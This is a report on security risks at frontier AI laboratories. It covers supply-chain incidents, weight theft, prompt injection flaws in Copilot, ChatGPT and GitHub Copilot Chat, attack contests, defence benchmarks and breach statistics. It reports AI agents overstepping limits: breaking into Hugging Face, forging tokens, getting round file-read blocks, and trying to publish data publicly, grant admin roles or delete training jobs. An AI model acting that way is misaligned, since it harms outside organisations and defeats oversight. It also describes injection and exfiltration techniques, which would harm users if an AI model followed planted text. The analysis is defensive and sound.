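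Five of the seven incidents began with a software package or a supplier that held a laboratory's data, and a sixth began with a contractor's credentials. None involved stolen assistant tokens, for which Salesloft Drift and Context AI remain the main public examples. But the intruders obtained things that a stolen assistant token could also provide, such as staff discussions and credentials left in code.

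### Has anyone stolen a frontier laboratory's weights?

A limited news search on 6 December 2026 found no report of a confirmed theft of weights from a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. This is some evidence that no such theft has happened, because weights are large, many people would have to investigate a theft, and stolen models might turn up in public. But the search cannot rule out a theft that a laboratory has missed or kept secret, since copying weights leaves the originals in place and a state could run the model privately for years.

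The latest incidents at laboratories differ in that the intruder was the laboratory's own AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents misused exposed credentials during internal security tests and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The most recent case that the search found dates from October. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data had instead broken into live systems, forged tokens and taken non-public records. The victims in that case were outside organisations, and no outsider stole anything from the laboratory, but the case suggests that a capable agent may seek access that nobody gave it.

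Accusations that Chinese companies have "stolen" American models usually concern distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. It also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". Distillation does not give the developer the original model's weights, and the new model may imitate the original well in some areas and badly in others. Because distillation requires only an ordinary customer's access, better protection of the weight environment would not prevent it.

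### Why some incidents become public

OpenAI disclosed the Mixpanel incident one day after it received a list of names and email addresses, but it never announced the 2023 theft of details about its technology. Although the technical details were almost certainly more valuable to a competitor, the Mixpanel data concerned customers, and privacy law often obliges companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost. The executives' reason for not announcing the 2023 theft was that the thief had taken no customer or partner information.

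The two package incidents became public partly because OpenAI could not replace its certificates without asking millions of people to update their apps, which would have been hard to do without an explanation. If the malware had taken only a key to an internal research system, the company could have changed the key quietly. OpenAI deserves some credit for candour, because its notices are fairly detailed and include the unflattering admission that two devices lacked the new protection. But outsiders have no comparable account of incidents that required no action from users.

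Criminals did much of the publicising in the Mercor and Mistral cases. Extortion gangs tend to exaggerate to make their victims worry about publicity, while victims have their own reasons to say little. The true volume of data probably lies between their accounts, and there may never be an independent count.

Plans to sell shares can also affect whether a company discloses an intrusion. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing. A company in that position has a strong reason to avoid news of an intrusion, but faces legal trouble if it hides something important from investors. Its decision will depend on whether its lawyers consider the loss important enough to report. That is easier to argue for a model's weights than for a few pages of research notes, so the public is least likely to hear about the theft of research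 secrets.

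## Security tests of assistants that read company data

The intruders at Salesloft and Context AI stole tokens, an attack that works no matter how well the assistant's model behaves. An outsider without a token may still be able to use an assistant's access through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the assistant will read. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against products from Microsoft, OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and the laboratories have helped run and publish large tests of how often it succeeds.

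### How an assistant comes to follow an outsider

When a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the model receives the request, its developer's instructions and the text of the messages as a single sequence. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison, a programmer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it, as an attack on the user, from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

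Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing an agent to forward a month of internal messages. When a user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, it forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to choose a victim.

Planted text causes a leak only if the assistant has something worth stealing and a way to send it. Willison gives three conditions, which must all hold for the same assistant:

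- it can read private data;
- it reads content that an outsider can influence;
- it can send information out.

An assistant that reads a researcher's mail, searches company documents and browses the web meets all three conditions, as does a coding agent that reads private code and looks up documentation online. The third condition is easy to meet by accident, because almost any web request can carry data out. Willison worries most about users who combine tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, since each tool may be safe alone and no single maker can protect the combination.

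Tampering requires less than a leak does, because the agent doesn't have to send anything out. An outsider who wants a coding agent to insert a weakness into a laboratory's software needs it only to read the planted text and edit the code. Coding agents also routinely run code, which exposes them to the only kind of prompt injection in RAND's 2024 list of routes to the weights.

### Flaws in Microsoft, OpenAI and GitHub products

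In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, leak company data. The recipient did not have to click anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw, named EchoLeak, in May, and Aim Labs made it public in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot draws on email, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, as United Nations University notes, so the attack could reach much of what a company writes down. Reddy and Gujral found in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several protections in turn, including a Microsoft filter meant to detect planted instructions. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

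Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how a hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches many sources and writes a report, leak the contents of a connected Gmail account. The user had to ask for research that used the web but did not have to open the email. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) states that Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and that it was fixed in early August.

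The data left from OpenAI's own servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* explains that this made the leak invisible to defences on the victim's computer or company network. Even a laboratory that carefully monitored its own outgoing traffic would have seen nothing unusual. Drift's customers were similarly unable to monitor Drift's servers.

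The third flaw, CamoLeak, is the most relevant to laboratories because it involved code. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that hidden comments could take control of GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that explains code and suggests changes. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Mayraz obtained cloud keys and descriptions of unrepaired security flaws from private repositories. Underhill (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, also lists source code and gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 out of 10. OODA Loop's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub repaired it in August 2025.

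| Flaw | Found by | Data within reach | What the user had to do | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Mail, files, Teams conversations | Nothing in particular | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Radware | A connected Gmail account | Connect Gmail and ask for web research | Unknown |
| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Omer Mayraz, Legit Security | Private code, cloud keys, unrepaired flaws | Use the assistant; OODA Loop also mentions clicking a link | Unknown |

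An attacker using CamoLeak could have obtained the same kind of cloud key that the intruder at npm found in private code, without needing a stolen token as that intruder did.

Similar flaws kept appearing in 2026. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects many of them, including one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that could leak files and another in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In July 2026 Ayush Paul, a security researcher, got Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had already restricted which web addresses the chat could visit, but Paul found a gap, which Anthropic then closed.

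Vendors have usually repaired these flaws by blocking the particular route a researcher found for getting data out. This is quick and effective, but the model may still follow planted text and leak data if another route exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues named Slack, GitHub and Notion as products that process laboratories' research secrets, and Willison's lists include a flaw of this kind in an assistant for each product.

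These findings do not show how often criminals or states use the technique. Microsoft could check for abuse of EchoLeak only in the records it kept, and a successful leak would look much like the assistant's normal activity. It is also unknown whether any laboratory had connected the affected products to its research. OpenAI, for instance, keeps code on GitHub, but its staff may not have used Copilot Chat there.

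### What happens when hundreds of people try

To measure how often indirect prompt injections succeed, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

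Each contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository, and tried to use it to make the agent take a specified harmful action while doing an ordinary task. In most scenarios, contestants also had to make the agent hide the action in its final answer, because users tend to read the answer and skip the long record of steps. In one scenario, the goal was to make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

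Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. Failure rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding agents failed least often, in 2.5 per cent of attempts across all models, compared with 4.8 per cent for agents that used tools such as mail and shopping services. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results.

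These rates probably understate the risk of theft in one respect, because they exclude most cases in which the assistant's answer showed signs of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its answer showed such signs in nearly half of those cases. A thief who has already received a laboratory's training notes may not mind if the researcher then notices something strange in the summary.

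In other respects, attackers in the contest had advantages that an outsider who emails a laboratory lacks. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They did not test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange.

More worryingly, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, with success rates from 44 to 81 per cent depending on the model. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker could thus practise on a publicly available assistant and have a fair chance against a different one inside a company. A model's general ability correlated only weakly with its resistance, and the correlation could have been chance. The developer's training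 methods seemed to matter more.

#### Defences that worked until someone studied them

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using attacks chosen for each one. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

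One defence, Spotlighting, uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Another repeats the user's request after the outside material to keep the model's response focused on that request. Against these defences, a fixed list of known attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent. When a program proposed an attack, observed the result, changed the wording and tried again, the success rate rose above 95 per cent for both. People in an accompanying contest also beat Spotlighting 265 times and the repeated-request defence 178 times.

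Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. Their result is a strong reason to distrust any score based on old attacks. However, they tested each defence alone, so the result does not show how well several defences work together.

### The developers' latest figures

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests. The benchmark measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had a rate of 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent for 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 8.5 per cent for 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the companies is approximate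 because they used different safeguards, though almost the same number of attacks. The improvement since the 2025 models is still large.

A model's score on the benchmark depends on the attacks used to test it. In an earlier release, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. The same model's rate is 4.8 per cent in the September card, for which Anthropic added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios to the results and changed some of the test conditions.

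Anthropic also published tests in which an automated attacker practised on the same scenarios used for scoring. It had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario. The safeguards in the first three rows below are probes, which are programs that inspect outside material before the model acts on it. The browser test used attacks prepared against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario. It used a second safeguard that also checks the agent's actions.

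| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

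The coding results are the least reassuring. The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but that attacker still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a stress test and points out that a real attacker cannot usually rehearse against the target or make 200 attempts without attracting attention. A well-funded state could rehearse on a copy of a typical coding setup, though it would have to guess the laboratory's settings.

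Most of Fable 5.1's failures occurred because a filter passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects possible hacking. All the stronger attacker's successes were against the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it made the agent easier to mislead. Anthropic says it is working on the problem. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

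Agents that operate a screen have quickly become more resistant to attack. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 seven months later was 14.3 per cent (two of 14 scenarios).

OpenAI has stopped using its older test of connectors, the one most directly about office assistants, because recent models scored too well for it to be informative. Those scores are good news, though Nasr and colleagues' results make a high score on a familiar test hard to interpret. OpenAI's own automated attacks now fail 99.79 per cent of the time against Astra, up from 96.23 per cent against its predecessor. In a separate test of workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra disclosed data it should not have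 in 4.3 per cent of runs. Giving it a policy on when to ask for approval left that figure almost unchanged, at 4.5 per cent.

Very low rates can still add up when an attack costs almost nothing to repeat. If an outsider sent planted emails to 1,000 employees' assistants, and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

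Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails on one copy of a model will usually fail on the others, and a thousand strange emails might well alert someone. Still, the calculation shows why a rate that would be excellent for most software is less reassuring in security.

### Is the problem inherent, or can layers contain it?

Willison argues that a filter which catches 95 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because attackers keep trying until one gets through. In his view, the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, preferably the assistant's ability to send data out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

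OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal and small-business accounts in June 2026, follows this approach. It uses fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to restrict outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still distort an answer. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, recommends the mode for people whose work or data puts them at higher risk, which seems to include anyone who trains frontier models. Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

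Anthropic has more confidence in layered defences. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system for its coding agent in which one program checks incoming material for planted instructions and another checks each proposed action, so an attack has to defeat both. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside tester commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with its automatic reviewer on, and 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and no reviewer.

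Most of the protection may come from the models rather than the layers, since the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average against the Claude models with auto mode off. The comparison with Codex is also limited, because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections built into each company's browser tools.

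Zero successes do not mean zero risk. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials to find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

3 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.4 per cent.

But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other, and if only the 72 scenarios count as separate trials, the limit is about 4 per cent. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones tested, none of which was designed to beat auto mode.

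Johann Rehberger, an experienced prompt injection researcher, published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode on 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the result. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger tricked the agent into running hostile code with an 80 per cent success rate. That figure comes from the best of three small samples. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, lists three, three and four successes out of five runs each, and notes that Rehberger does not offer them as a general rate. Ten successes in 15 runs still show that the layers of defence can fail against somebody who studies them.

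The better argument for auto mode is that asking users to approve each request works worse. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

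Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom work for the developers, agree with Willison that training better models is not enough and that designs should keep untrusted text away from decisions about what an agent does. They disagree with him about how much risk to accept. A company whose assistant drafts marketing emails may reasonably accept a rare leak in exchange for convenience. Willison's stricter standard suits a laboratory better, because it cannot recall its research notes once somebody has read them.

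### Tampering with the software itself

The contests and benchmarks only test how a genuine assistant handles hostile reading material. If an attacker tampers with the assistant's own software, the malicious code runs with whatever permissions the user gave the tool, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would offer no protection. The tampered editor extension that led to the theft of GitHub's own repositories in May 2026 worked this way.

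The two kinds of attack can also combine in coding agents, which install software as part of their work. Willison describes a case in which an outside package comes with instructions for the agent to fetch a second package, which then steals whatever data it can find. The request looks like a normal step in setting up a project, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise the attack. The waiting period for new packages that OpenAI was introducing in spring 2026 might help, provided that it also applies to packages an agent chooses and that someone exposes the second package as malicious before the period ends.

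Restrictions on which files an agent may read are a weaker defence. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a hostile web page could make Antigravity, Google's coding tool, collect code and cloud credentials. By default the tool blocked its agent from reading certain files, including the one that held the credentials, but the model found another way to open them. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials that would do little harm if stolen, such as those for a test account with a spending limit.

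### What agents can touch inside a laboratory

Attack success rates matter less if a misled agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, which give an unusually direct glimpse of what its own agents can reach. None involved an attacker. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it was asked to arrange read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control of a cloud account. In the third, it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

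The first incident, at a leading laboratory, meets Willison's third condition, a way to send information out. The other two incidents concern the step from the workspace to the weight environment, which Hacktron's test at OpenAI did not cover. An agent that can end training jobs is working close to the systems that produce weights, and one that can hand out administrative roles might give access to other systems. But stopping a job does not require permission to read the model being trained. Anthropic does not say whether the cloud account held any weights, or whether other controls would have stopped these actions if auto mode had not.

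For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises people to check Claude's actions themselves. Its experiment suggests these checks should be rare and separate from routine approvals. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests.

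## Counts and surveys of how common such breaches are

Case reports and security tests show that a connected tool can let an intruder in, but not how often that happens. Two yearly counts, by the US telecoms company Verizon and the security firm Mandiant, come closest to a rate. Their figures differ widely, but both can be right because the two companies count different things. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pooled cases from almost 100 contributors, found a third party involved in 48 per cent of breaches. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the firm's own investigations, lists a third party as the way in for 5 per cent.

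### What Verizon and Mandiant count

Verizon examined more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Its contributors include incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers.

Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly. It includes thefts of data that a vendor hosts for its customer, as at Snowflake, and intrusions that pass through a vendor into the customer's own systems, as later happened at Vercel. It also includes breaches through flaws in software that the customer bought and runs itself, even if the vendor never had access to the customer's systems. Exploited flaws were the first step in 31 per cent of all breaches, so they may account for a large part of the 48 per cent that involved a third party. A breach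 that used an AI assistant's stolen token would also count, but Verizon gives only one figure for all these cases combined.

Mandiant counts only the intruder's first way in, and only when its investigators could identify it. It defines a third-party compromise as one in which the intruder got into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and used them to reach others. It puts exploited flaws and tampered software packages in other categories. This definition is much closer to what happened at Salesloft and Context AI.

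The figures for stolen credentials also depend on which stage of the attack is counted.

| Count | Third party | Stolen credentials | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, first step | Not a category | 13% | Breaches, leaving out staff errors and misuse |
| Verizon, any stage | 48% | 39% | All breaches for third parties; as above for credentials |
| Mandiant, first way in | 5% | 9% | Investigations with a known entry point |
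| Mandiant, first way in, cloud only | 17% | 16% | Investigations of cloud intrusions |

The last row is the most relevant to connected assistants, which mostly work with mail, documents and code on other companies' servers. In a third of those intrusions, the attackers first got in through a third party or with stolen credentials. The row still leaves out some misuse of connections. In early 2025 one group telephoned employees and persuaded them to authorise a malicious version of a legitimate application. Mandiant classes that campaign as voice phishing, the largest cloud category at 23 per cent, although the intruders gained much the same access as they would have with a stolen OAuth token.

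Year-to-year changes also need careful reading, because Verizon changed how it collected and classified cases. Its third-party share rose from 30 to 48 per cent, but it had also begun collecting more cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns, where one theft from a vendor can add hundreds of victims. Its figure for stolen credentials as a first step fell from 22 to 13 per cent, but would have been 16 per cent if Verizon had not started listing pretexting, in which a criminal deceives someone in a live conversation, as a separate first step.

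### Why 48 per cent is not the chance of a breach

The 48 per cent figure is the share of breaches that involve a third party, not the chance that an integration will be breached. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 companies have 50 integrations each, and that 100 of the companies suffer a breach in one year. Of those breaches, 48 involve a third party and 12 begin with a stolen integration token. The third-party share is then 48 per cent, but only 12 of the 500,000 integrations were the starting point of a breach.

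Share of breaches that involve a third party: 48 ÷ 100 = 48 per cent.

Share of companies with such a breach: 48 ÷ 10,000 = 0.48 per cent.

Share of integrations that let an intruder in: 12 ÷ 500,000 = 0.0024 per cent.

If the same 100 breaches had happened among only 1,000 companies, each company's risk would be ten times higher, but the headline figure would still be 48 per cent. The missing denominator is the number of integrations in use, including those with which nothing went wrong, or, for the risk per company, the number of companies that could have suffered a breach. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, gives the same warning about ransomware, which also has a 48 per cent share.

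A full count of integrations would help in estimating a company's risk but would not be enough, because connections to the same vendor tend to be compromised together. All 12 companies in the example might be customers of one firm whose stored tokens were stolen, as Salesloft's were. A company's risk would then depend mainly on whether it used that firm, so the average over 500,000 integrations would be accurate for very few companies. The count would also give a token for one person's calendar the same weight as a token for every document in the company.

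### Infostealers and keys in public code

Verizon compared two years of ransomware victims with records of infostealer infections and other credential leaks. It found at least one such leak within the year for 73 per cent of the victims. In half of those cases, a leak had occurred in the 95 days before the victim's name became public.

This looks like strong evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, but leaks are so common that many would come shortly before an attack by chance. The larger organisations in the data had around 20 leaks a year. At an even rate, the number in any 95-day period would be:

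20 × 95 ÷ 365 ≈ 5.

There is firmer evidence that companies' logins leak several times a year, even at small organisations, where the median was seven. Verizon found that criminals who sell access to company networks typically asked about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. The price of an ordinary account is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker, though a seller who knew that the account belonged to a leading AI laboratory would surely ask for more.

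Coding agents may make these thefts more productive. Mandiant investigated a credential stealer that checked infected computers for AI command-line tools, used any it found to search for configuration files, and then looked for GitHub and npm tokens. Mandiant does not say how common this is.

Thieves can also find credentials in public code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting such leaks, scans the changes that developers publish on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in 2025, a rise of 34 per cent. But the number of public code changes rose faster, by 43 per cent, to about 1.94 billion. The rate was therefore:

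28.65 million ÷ 1,940 million × 1,000 ≈ 14.8 secrets per 1,000 changes.

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 15.8, so developers leaked slightly less per change but far more in total. A laboratory needs the rate to tell whether its developers are becoming more careless, though a thief benefits from the total.

GitGuardian also found almost 1.3 million exposed secrets for AI services, up 81 per cent, and reported that code changes written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. The comparison does not establish that the agent causes the leaks, because people who use it may have less programming experience or work on projects that need more keys. Laboratories still have good reason to scan what their agents write before publishing it.

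#### The Wiz study of AI companies

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, is the most relevant of these studies because it covers AI companies. Wiz, which sells cloud security, examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private companies that includes Anthropic, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found verified secrets from 65 per cent of these, or roughly 30 companies.

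Wiz searched more widely than ordinary scanners do, including old versions of code, deleted copies of repositories, logs and the personal repositories of people who worked for the companies. This is sensible because a thief could do the same, but it means that a single key published by one employee counts against a company, which is more likely to happen at a company with a large staff. Wiz found a leak at one company that had no public repositories of its own and found none at another that had 60.

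The 65 per cent figure counts trivial and serious leaks alike, and at least one was very serious. At a company that Wiz does not name, a token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, and may well have exposed their weights without any lateral movement. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed training data for many private models. Wiz reports no theft, and a "private model" could be anything from a small experiment to a company's main product. Still, the case suggests that when a laboratory keeps models on an outside platform, even minor ones, a thief may not need to break into its data centre to steal them.

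Almost half of Wiz's disclosures either never reached the company or received no reply, so some of those keys may have kept working.

### AI tools that staff adopt without approval

Verizon's contributors also supplied data on AI use on company computers, in which 45 per cent of employees used an AI service at least once every 15 days, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Of those who used AI services, 67 per cent did so through accounts that did not belong to the company. At the average company, more than 15 per cent of users had installed an unauthorised AI extension in their browser.

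Some of the data came from software that looks for sensitive material leaving a company. It recorded 858,440 policy violations involving AI tools, most often with source code. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent of them:

858,440 × 0.032 ≈ 27,000 violations.

The percentage is a share of alerts, not of employees or companies, so one person who uploads files every day can produce many of them. Companies that pay for such software may also have stricter rules than others, or more confidential information to protect.

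An upload discloses only what it contains, whereas an integration gives the vendor continuing access. A count of personal accounts would also have missed the connection that mattered at Vercel, because an employee made it with a work account. Verizon's figures make it likely that staff at most large companies have connected some tools without asking, but the figures do not measure how many of those tools hold tokens or how broad the tokens' scopes are. A laboratory can check this for its own workspace in the provider's list of applications that staff have authorised.

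A laboratory has less control over how quickly its vendors fix their weaknesses. Using data from inside vendors' cloud systems, Verizon found that half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions were still open after almost eight months. Only 23 per cent of the vendors had fully repaired missing or faulty multifactor authentication. These were not AI vendors in particular, and a young company with a popular new assistant could be better or worse at fixing such problems.

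### How far the figures apply to a frontier laboratory

Mandiant's cases come from organisations that have noticed something wrong and can pay for an investigation. Technology companies made up 17 per cent of its cases in 2025, more than any other industry, but this may be partly because they are more willing to hire outside investigators. Verizon's wider range of contributors reduces that bias but does not remove it. Failed attacks and those that nobody noticed are missing. Verizon acknowledges that public breaches are more likely to enter its data than classified ones, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because there are so many samples of it.

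The averages also hide large differences between industries. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), third parties were involved in 61 per cent of breaches in manufacturing and 32 per cent in healthcare. There is no such figure for frontier laboratories, and there are too few of them to affect the total. If ten laboratories had each suffered one breach during the year, and all ten were in Verizon's data, they would make up:

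10 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.05 per cent.

Verizon's margin of error for breaches is up to 0.9 percentage points, so thefts from every leading laboratory could leave its main figures unchanged.

Verizon links close to 15 per cent of breaches to states, and the share is probably higher for laboratories whose models governments regard as strategic. State intrusions also tend to last longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 122 days before an espionage intrusion was detected, compared with 14 days for all the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Both medians leave out intrusions that remain undetected. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a laboratory with that policy might discover a spy but have no record of how the spy got in.

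Martin-Vegue suggests starting with the published shares and adjusting them using an organisation's own evidence, such as past incidents, security test results and existing controls. This is sound advice for deciding what to fix first. The cloud figures justify giving vendors' tokens and stolen logins high priority, and Wiz's results justify searching employees' personal repositories. But a direct test is much stronger evidence. OpenAI learned more about its single sign-on from Hacktron's three-day intrusion than it could have from any industry percentage.

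None of this yields a probability that someone will steal a laboratory's weights. Such an estimate would need the number of thefts and the number of laboratories that were exposed to them, year by year. The public record contains no confirmed theft from a frontier laboratory, but the exposure is small too. Ten laboratories over four years give 40 laboratory-years, and the rule of thumb used earlier for tests with no successful attacks gives:

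3 ÷ 40 = 7.5 per cent.

Even if every theft had come to light, a record of no thefts would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 7.5 per cent for each laboratory. Any hidden thefts would make the true limit higher. Adding thousands of ordinary companies to the sample would not lower that limit, because they have no frontier weights to steal.

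## What laboratories have promised and what the law requires

Industry averages cannot show how well a particular laboratory protects its weights, so outsiders rely heavily on the safety policies that laboratories publish. These policies cover weights at some length but include very little about research secrets, which a stolen assistant connection is more likely to expose. Laws in Europe and California have begun to make some of the commitments in these policies enforceable, but they mostly let each company decide how strong its security should be.

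A single laboratory policy can mix commitments to specific protections, goals the laboratory might miss, recommendations for the whole industry, and descriptions of what the laboratory already does. A headline saying that a policy "calls for" defences against foreign states may therefore refer to a recommendation that the laboratory does not itself follow.

### Which thieves Anthropic plans to stop

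Anthropic protects its most capable models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which combines filters against misuse with measures against the theft of weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution because its next models were increasingly likely to need it.

The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. The attackers it covers roughly match RAND's third class, without the most capable insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, adds that Anthropic believes no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop the excluded attackers.

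The commentary lists ten controls on access to the weights, several of which would hinder an intruder coming from the workspace. For instance, two people must approve access to the weights, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The cloud systems also reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations, much as Okta's Salesforce account rejected the tokens stolen from Drift. However, Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the controls from the public version without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether two-person approval, for example, has exceptions.

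Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing centres whose security varies. Its models' abilities are improving faster than defences are. And as laboratories check customers more strictly and make it harder to copy a model from its answers, theft becomes more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

#### Suppliers, devices and research secrets

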